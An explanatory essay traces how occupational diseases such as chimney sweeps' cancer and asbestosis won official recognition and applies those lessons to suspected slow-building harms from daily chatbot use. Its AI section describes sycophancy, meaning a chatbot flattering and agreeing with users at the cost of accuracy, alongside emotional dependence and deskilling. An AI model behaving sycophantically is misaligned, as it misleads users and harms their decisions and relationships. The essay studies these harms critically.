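# What the history of occupational disease shows about recognizing slow-building harms from AI

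## What does it mean for a slow-building harm to be officially recognized?

Official records have long covered sudden workplace injuries better than work-related illnesses that develop over many years. If a machine crushes a worker's hand, the employer can record the date, the machine and the worker's name the same day. Lung scarring from fifteen years of breathing dust has no single date to record. By the time the worker notices he is short of breath, he may have changed jobs twice, and his doctor may reasonably suspect tobacco.

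In *Relational Disability and Invisible Illness in Industrial Britain*, the historian Coreen McGuire (2024) found this divide in the British coalfields, where breathlessness that fitted no medical category left far less trace in the records than accidents that ended in an amputation. Compensation law also favored accidents. British workers could claim compensation from their employers for accidents from 1897. In 1906 Parliament added only six industrial diseases (anthrax, a hookworm disease of miners, and poisoning by lead, mercury, phosphorus or arsenic) and left out diseases caused by dust. Miners whose lungs were damaged by coal dust had to wait until 1943, forty-six years after miners injured in accidents could first claim.

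A slow-building harm accumulates through repeated exposure, with no single event to mark it. Official recognition is a formal act (a listing, law, diagnosis, ruling or standard) by which a body with authority treats a harm as real and as due to a given cause. The long, well-documented history of occupational disease shows that such recognition usually comes late. That history bears on what it would take, including what evidence, to officially recognize a newer group of suspected harms, those that may come from using AI chatbots every day for months or years.

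### How an exposure becomes a known cause

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, defines an occupational disease as any disease contracted through exposure to risk factors at work. The ILO's *List of occupational diseases (revised 2010)* breaks this definition into two elements. There must be a causal relationship between a specific exposure and a specific disease, and the disease must occur more often among the exposed group than in the rest of the population. An accidental injury, such as a hand crushed in a machine, needs no such comparison because its cause is clear.

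The classic case is the scrotal cancer that Percivall Pott, a London surgeon, described in chimney sweeps in 1775. Pott wrote that the disease "seems to derive its origin from a lodgment of soot" in the folds of the skin. He was the first to identify an occupational cancer, though popular accounts often call it the first occupational disease of any kind to be identified. Pott himself remarked that everybody knew the disorders of painters, plumbers and white-lead workers.

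Exposure is contact with the suspected cause, measured by amount and duration, and the sweeps had a lot of it. In *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, the epidemiologist Richard Doll (1975) quotes the hospital notes of a 25-year-old sweep who had worked in soot since boyhood and, when young, had gone five or six years at a time without washing. Latency is the time between first exposure and when the harm appears. English sweeps started work as small children, and the cancer appeared most often between the ages of 30 and 40, so the latency was usually decades.

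British doctors accepted Pott's explanation at once, but doctors in other countries understandably resisted it, because their own sweeps hardly ever had the disease. Differences in exposure probably explain much of the gap. German sweeps washed from head to foot every day, and Scottish sweeps let a weighted broom down from the top of the chimney, while English children climbed inside the flue. The ILO has terms for two patterns of this sort, both of which count towards a finding of cause. As exposure increases, more people become ill in an exposure–response relationship, and the exposed person's illness is more severe in an exposure–effect relationship.

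Relative risk is how many times more common a harm is among exposed people than among otherwise similar unexposed people. If 30 of 1,000 exposed workers fall ill, and 10 of 1,000 similar unexposed workers do, the relative risk is 30 ÷ 10, or 3. Epidemiologists also use relative risk to estimate the attributable share, which is the part of the cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure. They usually calculate it as (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk, which in this example is two thirds, or 20 of the 30 cases.

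The hard part is finding people who really are "otherwise similar." Doll recounts a study by Case and Lea of British veterans who drew pensions for mustard gas poisoning in the First World War. Twenty-nine of them had died of lung cancer, against 14 expected from national rates, a relative risk of about 2. Case and Lea then looked at men with pensions for bronchitis who had not served abroad after the gas came into use, and again found 29 deaths, against 14.4 expected. Almost all the gassed men had bronchitis too, so the bronchitis could explain the whole excess, and the veterans' figures couldn't be used to tell whether the gas had contributed. Mustard gas does cause cancer, however. Among 485 men who had manufactured it in Japan, where the exposure was longer and heavier, 33 died of cancers of the respiratory tract, against 0.9 expected.

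Even a sound relative risk shows only general causation, meaning that an exposure can cause a harm, and not specific causation, meaning that it caused the harm in a particular person. In the invented example above, the exposure plainly can cause the disease, but no one can tell which 20 workers got it from the exposure and which 10 would have had it anyway. At a relative risk of 2, a worker with the disease is as likely to have got it from the exposure as not, which is why some official bodies look for a doubling of risk. The sweeps' risk was much higher. In the 1910s their death rate from scrotal cancer was still 350 times that of farm labourers, according to figures that Doll cites. At that level the attributable share is above 99 percent, so a sweep with this cancer had almost certainly got it from soot.

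### Six kinds of recognition

Chimney sweeps' cancer had as strong a case as any disease for quick legal recognition, but Parliament did not forbid young people to climb chimneys until 1840, and the authorities did not enforce the Act for another 35 years. Britain added the disease to its compensation list in 1907, 132 years after Pott's chapter on it.

Recognition can mean at least six things: a name in the medical literature, a diagnosis in a manual, a place on a compensation list, an exposure limit, a court's finding of liability, or a company's own admission. The name and the admission are not official recognition in the strict sense, because journals and companies have no authority to settle the matter for anyone else. But a name or an admission often helps bring about official recognition.

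Once a disease is named in the medical literature, patients have an explanation for their illness and other doctors know what to look for, but the name alone does not bring compensation. A disease can also be named long before there is agreement on its cause. In 1879 Härting and Hesse identified as cancer the lung disease that was killing about half the miners of Schneeberg and Jáchymov, on either side of the border between Saxony and Bohemia. According to Doll, doctors then commonly attributed the cancers to silicosis, a scarring of the lungs by stone dust, in an inbred population with a hereditary weakness. Margarethe Uhlig, who came from Schneeberg, suggested radiation in 1921, but resistance to the idea lasted until after 1945, more than sixty years after the disease was identified as cancer.

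When a manual lists a diagnosis, doctors have shared criteria for making it. The two main manuals for mental conditions are the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). An entry makes it easier for patients to get treatment and have insurers pay for it, and it lets health services count cases. Most entries describe a condition without specifying its cause, so a person can have a recognized disorder but no recognized claim against anyone.

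A compensation list links a condition to a cause and makes it a basis for payment. In Britain, a disease on the list is called a prescribed disease, and workers in specified jobs can receive benefit for it. Such lists often carry a presumption, a rule that a listed disease in a listed job counts as caused by the work unless someone shows otherwise. Workers then do not have to prove specific causation, which they could seldom do. They also do not have to show that the employer did wrong. *'Bottom dog men'*, a study of disability in the Scottish coalfields, traces that no-fault principle to the 1897 Act on accidents.

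But a list helps only the people it describes. Observers had acknowledged byssinosis, a lung disease caused by cotton dust, in the nineteenth century. When Britain began to compensate it in 1941, the scheme excluded women, who McGuire notes were most of the workforce. Studies in Britain, Canada, Norway and the United States had found an excess of lung cancer among men who made gas or coke from coal, but in 1975 Doll noted that Britain had still not prescribed the disease. The ILO's list, which countries may use as a model, did not name a mental disorder until 2010, when it added post-traumatic stress disorder, which doctors diagnose by reference to a traumatic event. Every other mental disorder falls under an open item, which requires a direct link between the exposure and the illness in each case.

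An exposure limit is a legal cap on how much of a substance or activity people may be exposed to. It does nothing for people who are already ill, and it protects later workers only if someone checks compliance. The 1840 Act set a crude limit, a ban based on age, and protected hardly anyone for 35 years.

A court deciding liability, by contrast, looks back at one person's injury and can award damages well above the benefit that a list provides. But the claimant faces a heavier burden of proof, and normally has to establish both general and specific causation, and often also that the defendant knew or should have known of the danger. Litigation can also force internal documents into the open, which matters for slow-building harms.

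When a company admits a fact, the person harmed no longer has to prove it. The admission may also lead to a warning, a change to the product or a quicker payment. It may establish when the company first knew of the danger, and that date can decide other people's cases. Companies therefore have reason to avoid admissions, and many settle claims without making one.

### Three suspected harms from AI

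Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. For example, a woman describes a quarrel with her sister to a chatbot every evening, is told each time that she was right, and after some months stops calling her sister. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) gathers reports of harm ranging from bad financial and medical decisions to delusional thinking. The reports come from journalism, research and public reporting, so they cannot show how common these harms are. It also lists unanswered questions about the companies, including what they knew of the risk before they released their models and how many complaints they had received, and answers to these would come close to an admission.

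Emotional dependence is a need for an AI system that persists even though it harms the user or crowds out other relationships. A teenager might talk to a companion chatbot until two in the morning, stop seeing friends, and continue even when his schoolwork suffers. Heavy use alone does not meet the definition, and many people enjoy such conversations without these problems. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) notes that neither the ICD nor the DSM includes addiction to generative AI as a formal diagnosis, and that epidemiological data on its extent are lacking.

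Deskilling is the loss of an ability that comes from letting a system do the task. An office worker who has a chatbot draft every letter may find, a year later, that she struggles to begin one herself. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe the skill as wasting gradually and partially, with no fixed point at which it is gone. They also note that adults who already know arithmetic lose little or nothing by using a calculator, so handing a task to a machine is not in itself a harm. Whether it does harm depends largely on which skill it is and whether the person had already learned it.

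All three harms are too diffuse for Pott to have noticed. A single flattering reply or drafted letter does next to nothing, so no one use stands out as the cause. The effects are also spread thinly across users. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates of more than a billion users of generative AI. If a harm affected one user in a thousand, it would affect a million people, but a family doctor with 2,000 patients could expect to see two of them at most. According to Doll, every occupational cancer discovered before 1915 came to light because a clinician or pathologist noticed several cases of a rare disease in patients with similar work. That method would not work for these harms, which involve neither a rare disease nor a cluster of cases.

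Sycophancy, dependence and deskilling also occur without AI. Friends flatter, people become dependent on one another, and people lose skills for many reasons. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) has a separate category, work-related diseases, for illnesses with several causes, in which the job may play a part alongside other risk factors. These AI harms are much closer to that category than to the sweeps' cancer. The problem with the mustard gas pensioners also applies here. If heavy users of chatbots turn out to be lonelier than other people, the chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have turned to chatbots for company.

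Slow-building harms are easy to overlook, even for researchers. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that a violent or hateful reply is visible in a single text, whereas growing dependence may show only across many conversations. They searched some 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2025 by keyword and found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health and none on deskilling. Searching only titles and abstracts will miss some work, but hardly enough to change the finding that few papers study these harms.

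The person harmed by a chatbot may be worse placed than the miner in one respect, because the harm may have no connection to a job. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that about 70 percent of ChatGPT traffic has nothing to do with work. The miner's claim eventually went to a system built around his employment, with a known employer and occupation. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot at home has no employer to notify, and no compensation list covers what he was doing.

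## How was asbestos disease recognized, and why did it take so long?

Asbestos workers had an employer, a known trade and a government inspectorate with the right to enter the factory, and recognition of their diseases still took decades. Asbestos is the name for several fibrous minerals that resist fire and acid. Manufacturers spun them into cloth and put them into pipe insulation and brake linings. Breathing the dust can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that slowly leaves a person short of breath. It can also cause lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year of appearing. Tweedale and Hansen (1998), in *Protecting the Workers*, give these dates for Britain:

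| Disease | Latency | Landmark medical article | Added to the British list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 15 years or more | 1924 | 1931 | 7 years |
| Lung cancer | 20 years or more | 1955 | 1985 | 30 years |
| Mesothelioma | 30 years or more | 1960 | 1966 | 6 years |

The latencies are approximate. In the dusty factories before 1930, asbestosis could develop in under five years. The gaps also make the authorities look quicker to act than they were, because the first official warning about asbestos dust came twenty-six years before the 1924 article.

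### The warnings before 1928

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to work as a factory inspector in Britain, reported that breathing asbestos dust had proved injurious, as one might expect from the sharp, glass-like particles a medical inspector had seen under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, a history written for the European Environment Agency, point out that she also explained why she could not prove this. She wrote that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it. Only comparative mortality statistics would convince anyone, she explained, and an inspector had neither the time nor the opportunity to compile them for a single factory.

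A year later Montague Murray, a London hospital physician, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years, ten of them in the carding room, where machines comb out the fibre. The man told him that ten people had been working in that room when he joined and he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case in 1906 to a government committee on compensation for industrial diseases. He added that, from what he heard, firms now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down, so the disease was less likely to occur. The committee left asbestos out. Nobody checked the story of the nine dead workmates or examined the people then working in the factory. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and included designs for equipment to catch the dust. The authorities largely ignored him too.

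The British Factory Department surveyed the industry in 1910–11 and found no sign of a serious hazard. Animal experiments in 1912 produced mild lung scarring, but another inquiry in 1917 found nothing new. By 1918, according to Gee and Greenberg, American and Canadian insurers were declining to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the work was harmful. (*Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* dates the refusals to shortly after 1918.) An insurer can refuse a customer on suspicion alone, whereas a factory inspector who wants a new rule has to persuade ministers and manufacturers.

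Nellie Kershaw worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale, Lancashire. Her doctor, Walter Joss, diagnosed "asbestos poisoning" in 1922, and she died two years later. The pathologist William Cooke testified at her inquest that mineral particles from asbestos were, beyond reasonable doubt, the primary cause of the scarring in her lungs and therefore of her death (Bartrip, 1998, *Too little, too late?*). Joss said he saw ten to twelve such cases a year.

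However, Kershaw's lungs also showed chronic tuberculosis, which weakened the case in officials' eyes. According to Merewether and Price's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (1930), the patient who finally prompted an inquiry was an asbestos worker with badly scarred lungs who was in a Glasgow hospital in February 1928. Joss's ten or twelve cases a year had not prompted one, but this patient had no tuberculosis and had never worked in another dusty trade, which left no rival explanation for his disease.

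### The study of 363 workers

Edward Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain breathed pure or nearly pure asbestos dust at work. During 1928 and 1929 he examined 374 of them. He took each person's full work and medical history, examined their chest, and obtained X-rays of 133. He excluded 11 people whose lung changes might have come from earlier work in quarries, coal mines or other dusty places. He found definite asbestosis in 95 of the remaining 363, or 26.2 percent. Another 21 showed early signs, which he did not count. His colleague Charles Price, an engineer, wrote the second half of their report, on how to suppress the dust.

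The figures by length of employment made the case:

| Years employed | Examined | With asbestosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

This is a clear exposure–response relationship, and Merewether found a second one between the amount of dust and disease. Spinners, who worked in less dust, had much less disease than workers in dustier jobs and took longer to develop it. Age and sex made no difference.

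Accounts of the study differ on how many workers had asbestosis after twenty years. Tweedale and Hansen say four out of five, while Gee and Greenberg say 66 percent. The original report supports the higher figure, with 17 of 21. The 66 percent probably comes from a neighbouring table that sorts the same people by age, in which 31 of the 47 workers in their forties, or 65.9 percent, had the disease. With only 21 people in the twenty-year group, one diagnosis more or fewer would change the share by about five percentage points.

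Merewether had deliberately chosen long-serving people, so the quarter he found with the disease overstated the rate among all asbestos workers. When he corrected for this, the rate across these parts of the industry fell to somewhat less than 1 in 8. But he had examined almost no one who was absent that day, so he missed workers who had already left because of ill health. Staff turnover also hid the disease. Of 775 workers in several factories, 62 percent had been there for less than five years and only 17 people for twenty or more, so most had not been there long enough to fall ill.

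### Recognition, with exclusions

The government acted quickly once it had the results. The Asbestos Industry Regulations, dated 31 December 1931, required exhaust ventilation for the dustiest processes. A parallel scheme let workers claim compensation for asbestosis and set up annual examinations by a Medical Board, whose doctors could suspend a sick worker from the industry. Britain was the first country to recognize asbestosis officially.

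Two factory inspectors and three representatives of the manufacturers worked out the dust controls. They set the threshold for action at the dust level found in a well-kept spinning room without exhaust ventilation. Merewether had asked for a lower level than he had seen in spinning rooms, and his figures supported this. Among workers in less dusty jobs, the disease was uncommon for about fifteen years, then became roughly as common as it was after five years in dustier jobs. Lower dust had mainly postponed the disease, and few spinners had done the job long enough to show it.

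The scheme also recognized the disease only in certain workers. After industry lobbying, it applied only to "scheduled areas", the parts of a factory where the main processes took place. Workers elsewhere got no medical examinations and often no compensation. At the Rochdale factory, about 500 people, half the workforce, worked in scheduled areas. The medical scheme left out laggers, who insulated pipes and boilers with asbestos, and another clause excluded people who mixed asbestos materials for no more than eight hours a week. A director of Turner & Newall, the group that owned the Rochdale factory, wrote of "stretching the regulations to suit our own ends".

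Time limits excluded more workers. Anyone who had left the industry before 1 May 1931 had no claim. Those who left later had three years to make one, though the disease commonly takes fifteen years or more to appear. A woman who carded asbestos for eight years and then left to raise children could easily fall ill after her right to claim had expired. Parliament extended the limit to five years in 1939 and abolished it in 1948.

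As early as 1932, Merewether found that packers, warehousemen and storekeepers, whom the scheme excluded, were also at risk, and he recommended including them. The manufacturers met beforehand to organize their resistance, promised the Home Office that they would interpret the scheme broadly, and succeeded in keeping these workers out of it. The exclusion of laggers, who installed insulation, lasted longer and probably did more harm. In the early 1960s the American physician Irving Selikoff, whom one industry representative called a "disturbing sore thumb", examined 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years' exposure and found asbestosis in 339, or 86 percent. This was slightly higher than the rate Merewether had found among factory workers with the same length of service.

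Even inside the scheduled areas, workers struggled to get the disease recognized. Tweedale and Hansen, using company records that emerged in American litigation, count 139 workers in the whole industry whom the Medical Board had suspended for asbestosis by 1940. Merewether alone had found 95 cases in a sample of 363. A family could claim after a death only if the Board certified asbestosis as the cause, and it issued 15 such certificates between 1932 and 1940. Official figures record 148 deaths from the disease between 1931 and 1940. Lily Taylor, who carded and spun asbestos at Rochdale for thirty years, was examined eleven times between 1931 and 1947, and each time the Board decided on "no action". She died in 1957 of heart failure and asbestosis.

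The doctors had difficulty diagnosing early asbestosis, which is hard to tell from bronchitis or tuberculosis, and they X-rayed only about one worker in ten. Some workers did not want to be suspended, because that usually meant a worse-paid job or none. But the Board's caution allowed the industry to point to the small number of suspensions as a sign that the problem was small. Enforcement was also weak. Gee and Greenberg report two prosecutions under the regulations between 1931 and 1968.

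### Two cancers that the scheme had not foreseen

In the mid-1930s, doctors began to report lung cancer in people with asbestosis. By 1938 two German researchers, Nordmann and Sorge, were calling it the occupational cancer of asbestos workers and estimating that about 12 percent of asbestosis patients might develop it. In 1943 the German government made lung cancer compensable when it occurred with any degree of asbestosis, as *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* recounts. Britain did not do the same until 1985.

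Specialists who reviewed the evidence in the 1940s could not agree on whether asbestosis was linked to lung cancer. *Squamous Cell Carcinoma Occurring in Asbestosis of the Lung* (Cureton, 1948) describes three reviews. One reviewer examined nineteen known cases and found no reliable answer, another found a significantly high rate of cancer at autopsy, and the third review left the question open. There were too few asbestos workers and too few published autopsies to settle it. *A Further Study of the Incidence of Cancer of the Lung* (Kennaway and Kennaway) reports 75 fatal cases of asbestosis in England and Wales from 1939 to 1944, compared with 2,699 of silicosis.

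Richard Doll provided the missing comparison with national death rates in 1955, in a paper that Turner & Newall tried to keep out of print. He followed 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in the dusty parts of the Rochdale factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, about 14 times the 0.8 deaths expected from national rates, which implies that about 93 percent of those deaths were attributable to the work. Yet Britain took another thirty years to list lung cancer as an occupational disease of asbestos workers, and then only for those who also had asbestosis.

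Gee and Greenberg attribute part of the delay to smoking. When the German authorities reached their conclusion, lung cancer was still fairly rare, so an excess stood out. By the 1950s smoking had made it common. Later studies showed that the two risks multiply. Asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer about 5 times and smoking alone about 10 times, but together they raised it more than 50 times. A smoker with lung cancer who had worked with asbestos therefore had two plausible causes for his illness, and a company could always blame the smoking.

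Mesothelioma is so rare that a cluster is hard to miss. In the mid-1950s C. A. Sleggs, a doctor in Kimberley, South Africa, became disturbed by the number of these tumours among his patients, many of whom had come to him as suspected tuberculosis cases. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) describes patients who at first seemed to have little in common. They included housewives, cattle herders, a water bailiff, an insurance agent and an accountant, and none of them was working in an asbestos mine at the time. The link to asbestos appeared only when the researchers traced where each person had lived and worked, back to childhood. The accountant, for example, had left the mining area at the age of seven.

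Published accounts of this work give the number of cases as either 33 or 47, and both are right. The article describes 33, all but one with probable exposure to blue asbestos. A note at the end brings the total to 47 by the end of June 1960, with possible exposure in 45. Tissue showed signs of asbestosis in only eight of the 33, and the evidence of exposure for the other 25 was circumstantial. Four patients were especially important evidence against some other local cause, because they had handled asbestos in industry and, as far as anyone could discover, had never been in the mining district.

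The link between asbestos and mesothelioma was confirmed quickly. Newhouse and Thompson (1965) searched fifty years of specimens at the London Hospital, where a pathologist had confirmed 83 cases of mesothelioma, and could trace the histories of 76. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. Britain listed mesothelioma as an industrial disease the next year. Asbestos also caused a great many lung cancers, but mesothelioma was recognized five times faster because hardly anything else could explain it.

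### The latency lacuna

Murray's remark in 1906 that firms were now controlling the dust was the first of many such claims. Gee and Greenberg call the underlying problem the latency lacuna, a gap in knowledge that opens when conditions change before the harm from earlier conditions appears. Suppose a factory installs exhaust fans in 1932. Lung cancer takes 20 to 25 years to develop, so nobody can know until the mid-1950s whether the new level of dust is safe. If the factory has installed better fans by the time the cancers appear, the manager can truthfully say that they come from conditions that no longer exist, but nobody can know for another twenty years whether the present conditions are safe.

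Doll's study had this problem. In 1955 few of the Rochdale workers had spent their whole careers under the post-1931 rules, so he could measure the risk from earlier conditions well but could barely measure the risk under the new rules. Researchers who followed the same group, including the company's doctor, told a New York conference in 1964 that the specific hazards to life might have been completely eliminated. But when Selikoff and the Factory Department included people who used asbestos products as well as those who made them, neither found that disease rates were falling.

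The mistake in each case was to treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. Failing to find harm comes close to showing safety only if researchers have studied the right people for long enough, with a method that can detect the harm. Among the insulation workers Selikoff studied, the excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up. Researchers who followed the same men for only ten years could have honestly reported that they found no harm.

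Healthy survivors also made asbestos work seem safer than it was. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed out to him the healthy pensioners who came back for the annual party. This overlooked the people the dust had killed. Deane had described the same error in 1898.

The gap could be worse for AI systems. An asbestos factory might keep the same machines for decades, whereas companies replace chatbot models within months. A study of how using a particular model for two years affects people will nearly always describe a model that its maker has already withdrawn.

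### Ignored warnings, or hindsight?

Historians accept most of these dates but disagree about blame. Gee and Greenberg see the years from 1898 to 1928 as a plain case of ignored warnings, because competent observers reported harm, nobody refuted them, and the government could have surveyed workers' health and dust exposure with the methods of the time. Tweedale and Hansen, who focus on the years after 1931, also find that government, industry and doctors had plenty of warning.

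Bartrip thinks this picture comes from gathering scattered remarks and reading them in hindsight. The women inspectors' report for 1899 gave asbestos less than six lines in a 536-page volume. A standard work on dangerous trades, published in 1902, mentioned it once in 891 pages. The industry was small, with 3,762 employees at the 1921 census. The disease developed slowly and was easy to mistake for tuberculosis, and people who had it tended to leave the factory, where inspectors would no longer see them. After a clear case turned up in 1928, rules followed in under four years. Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector who had resigned over the government's failure to ban lead paint, praised the speed of the response.

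In *Rejoinder*, a later reply to two of his critics, Bartrip concedes that the 1931 rules did not go far enough, but says that this became apparent only in the 1960s. He acknowledges support from Turner & Newall and unrestricted access to its archive. Gee, on the other side of the debate, had worked for the unions.

Bartrip is right about the speed after 1928 and that nobody in 1931 could have written rules against mesothelioma. His account of the earlier period is less convincing. The evidence was thin largely because nobody had looked for it. Merewether needed little beyond work histories, chest examinations and some X-rays, and a smaller inquiry of the same kind was possible in 1906, starting with the carding room Murray's patient had described. It would have had fewer long-serving workers to examine, which counts somewhat in Bartrip's favour. In a book published after his death, Legge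 wrote that, looking back, it was impossible not to feel that opportunities had been "badly missed". Bartrip reads this as the ordinary regret of a man reviewing his career.

Bartrip's defence of the rules in operation compares deaths with imports from the wrong years. He notes that recorded deaths from asbestosis in 1957 were double those of 1931, while imports of raw asbestos had grown more than sevenfold, and concludes that the industry had become safer for its size. But people who died in 1957 had mostly breathed the dust of the 1930s and 1940s. Later figures support this objection. According to Tweedale and Hansen, cases of asbestosis rose from 20 or 30 a year in the 1950s to more than 100 a year by the late 1960s. Dust levels in the regulated rooms probably did fall, as Doll believed, but the death figures for 1957 cannot show how much the danger had fallen.

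### What moved events after 1960

Medical evidence was enough to get mesothelioma listed, but it did much less to change working conditions. Regulations in 1969 set a limit on dust in factories. The limit took no account of cancer, and one researcher later calculated that about one in ten workers exposed at that level would get asbestosis.

Much of the pressure for further action came from outside medicine. Television programmes covered asbestos in 1971 and 1975, and the second was about conditions at Acre Mill, a plant in Yorkshire. The local member of parliament, Max Madden, complained officially that inspectors had not enforced the 1931 rules there. The Parliamentary Ombudsman agreed with much of his complaint. In 1976 the government appointed a committee of inquiry. Its 1979 report recommended tighter limits, licences for contractors who removed asbestos, and bans on blue asbestos and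 sprayed insulation, both of which the industry had already largely given up.

In 1978 Nancy Tait, the widow of an asbestos victim, founded the Society for the Prevention of Asbestosis and Industrial Diseases, which helped people claim compensation and criticized the government's medical panels. In 1986 the society pointed out that a doctor on the London panel was also a consultant to an asbestos producer. Tait also helped reveal that Turner Brothers was still paying some widows £1 a week, on terms that had hardly changed since the 1930s. The company then had to improve its awards.

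Most of the committee's recommendations had still not been implemented in 1982, when Yorkshire Television showed *Alice, a Fight for Life*, a two-hour film, at peak viewing time. Its subject, Alice Jefferson, was 47 and had mesothelioma after working at Acre Mill for a few months. Doll, whose own study had established the lung cancer risk, criticized the film as unscientific and emotional. The government responded to the film by implementing the recommendations, and in 1984 it introduced licensing and cut the exposure limits again. These changes did not rest on any new scientific finding. The mesothelioma evidence was already more than twenty years old, and the film showed a large audience one recognizable person with the disease.

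Britain banned all forms of asbestos in 1999. In *Asbestos and disease*, Järvholm and Burdorf (2024) date the early warnings only from the 1930s, closer to Bartrip's starting point than to Gee and Greenberg's, but still judge that the general bans came rather late. A Dutch study that Gee and Greenberg cite estimated that the Netherlands would have spared some 34,000 people if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when the mesothelioma evidence was widely accepted, instead of in 1993.

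## How strong must the evidence be before a disease goes on the official list?

Lung cancer caused by asbestos took thirty years to reach the British list, partly because smoking causes lung cancer too. Many diseases considered for listing today raise the same difficulty because they also have causes outside work. In Britain, ministers make the final decision on the advice of the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council, an independent body set up under a 1946 Act. It usually has 17 members, mostly medical and scientific experts, with equal numbers representing workers and employers. The Council publishes its usual threshold for evidence and the arithmetic behind it.

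### From "reasonable certainty" to a doubled risk

The Social Security Contributions and Benefits Act 1992 sets two conditions for listing a disease. The disease must be a risk of the occupation and not one common to everybody, and it must be possible to attribute particular cases to the work "with reasonable certainty". The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council reads this phrase as "more likely than not", the standard of proof civil courts and social security tribunals normally apply. It explains its reasoning in a public guide, *Deciding which diseases should be covered by Industrial Injuries Disablement Benefit (IIDB)*.

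Some diseases meet this standard without any statistics. Mesothelioma in Britain almost always comes from work. A worker with occupational asthma may improve on holiday, get worse on returning and test allergic to a substance she is exposed to only at work. Watterson and O'Neill (2015), in *Double trouble on relative risk for occupational diseases*, describe a more recent example. In 2000 American officials learned that eight people who had worked at a microwave-popcorn factory had severely obstructed airways. In 2008 the Council recommended listing their disease, bronchiolitis obliterans, for people who work with the flavouring responsible. The disease is so rare that the Council could presume the cause from its clinical features.

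But a lung cancer caused by asbestos looks the same as one caused by tobacco. For diseases like this, the Council can only estimate how likely it is that work caused the disease in a person with a given job, and it bases that estimate on the relative risk.

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people generally develop a disease, and 20 in every 1,000 people in a certain job. Ten of those 20 would have become ill anyway, so each of the 20 has an even chance of owing the disease to work. If the job has fewer cases, the chance falls:

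| Cases per 1,000 in the job | Expected anyway | Extra cases | Relative risk | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 1/2 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 1/6 |

The last column uses the usual formula, (*RR* − 1) ÷ *RR*, where *RR* is the relative risk. With 15 cases, for example, it gives (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5, or one third. For a given relative risk, the answer is the same whether the disease is rare or common. If *b* people per 1,000 get the disease without the exposure, then *RR* × *b* get it with the exposure, and (*RR* − 1) × *b* of those are extra cases. Dividing the extra cases by the total cancels *b*. Extra cases make up more than half the total exactly when the relative risk is above 2, so "more likely than not" means the exposure more than doubles the risk.

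This makes the rule all or nothing. All the sick workers can qualify for benefit at a relative risk of 2.1, when the job caused about 52 percent of their cases, but none can at 1.9, when it caused about 47 percent.

### What else the Council weighs

A single study with a relative risk above 2 is rarely enough to list a disease. The Council looks for several studies that agree, and it gives less weight to studies that are too small or compare the wrong groups. It also considers what happened to the most heavily exposed workers, whether the finding is biologically plausible, and whether it applies to workers in Britain.

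The exposure also has to be something officials can write into a rule. A benefit official can check whether a man worked at a coke oven for ten years, but not how much of a particular vapour he breathed. Pesticides did not meet this requirement in January 2026. The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's *Minutes of the hybrid meeting* (2026) record evidence of a raised risk of Parkinson's disease, but farm workers use a vast number of compounds, and the Council would have to evaluate each separately. It decided not to take the topic forward for the time being.

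Before any of this arithmetic means much, the association has to be causal. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine viewpoints from which to judge that:

- Strength: how large is the relative risk?
- Consistency: do different researchers find the association in different places and at different times?
- Specificity: is it confined to particular workers and a particular disease?
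- Temporality: did the exposure come before the disease?
- Biological gradient: do people with more exposure have more disease?
- Plausibility: could a known biological mechanism explain it?
- Coherence: does a causal explanation fit the other known facts about the disease?
- Experiment: does the disease become rarer when someone reduces the exposure?
- Analogy: does a similar exposure cause a similar disease?

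Hill thought that none of his considerations for judging causation could settle the matter alone, and he did not intend them as a checklist. Merewether's table of asbestos workers by length of service is a good example of one of them, biological gradient. Another is temporality, or whether the exposure came before the disease. Hill warned that this could be hard to establish for slow diseases, because the early stages of an illness may change how a person behaves.

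Council members disagree about how much plausibility should count. In January 2026 the chair, Gillian Leng, wanted the Council to consider possible mechanisms routinely. Another member feared that it would then drop topics with a strong association just because nobody yet understood how the exposure caused the disease. The history of soot supports that concern, since its link to cancer was reported in 1775, when nobody could have explained the mechanism.

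The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) deals only with general causation. Its expert panels place an agent in Group 1 if it causes cancer in humans, 2A if it probably does, 2B if it possibly does, and 3 if the evidence does not allow a classification. The grade reflects the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1, although smoking is far more dangerous.

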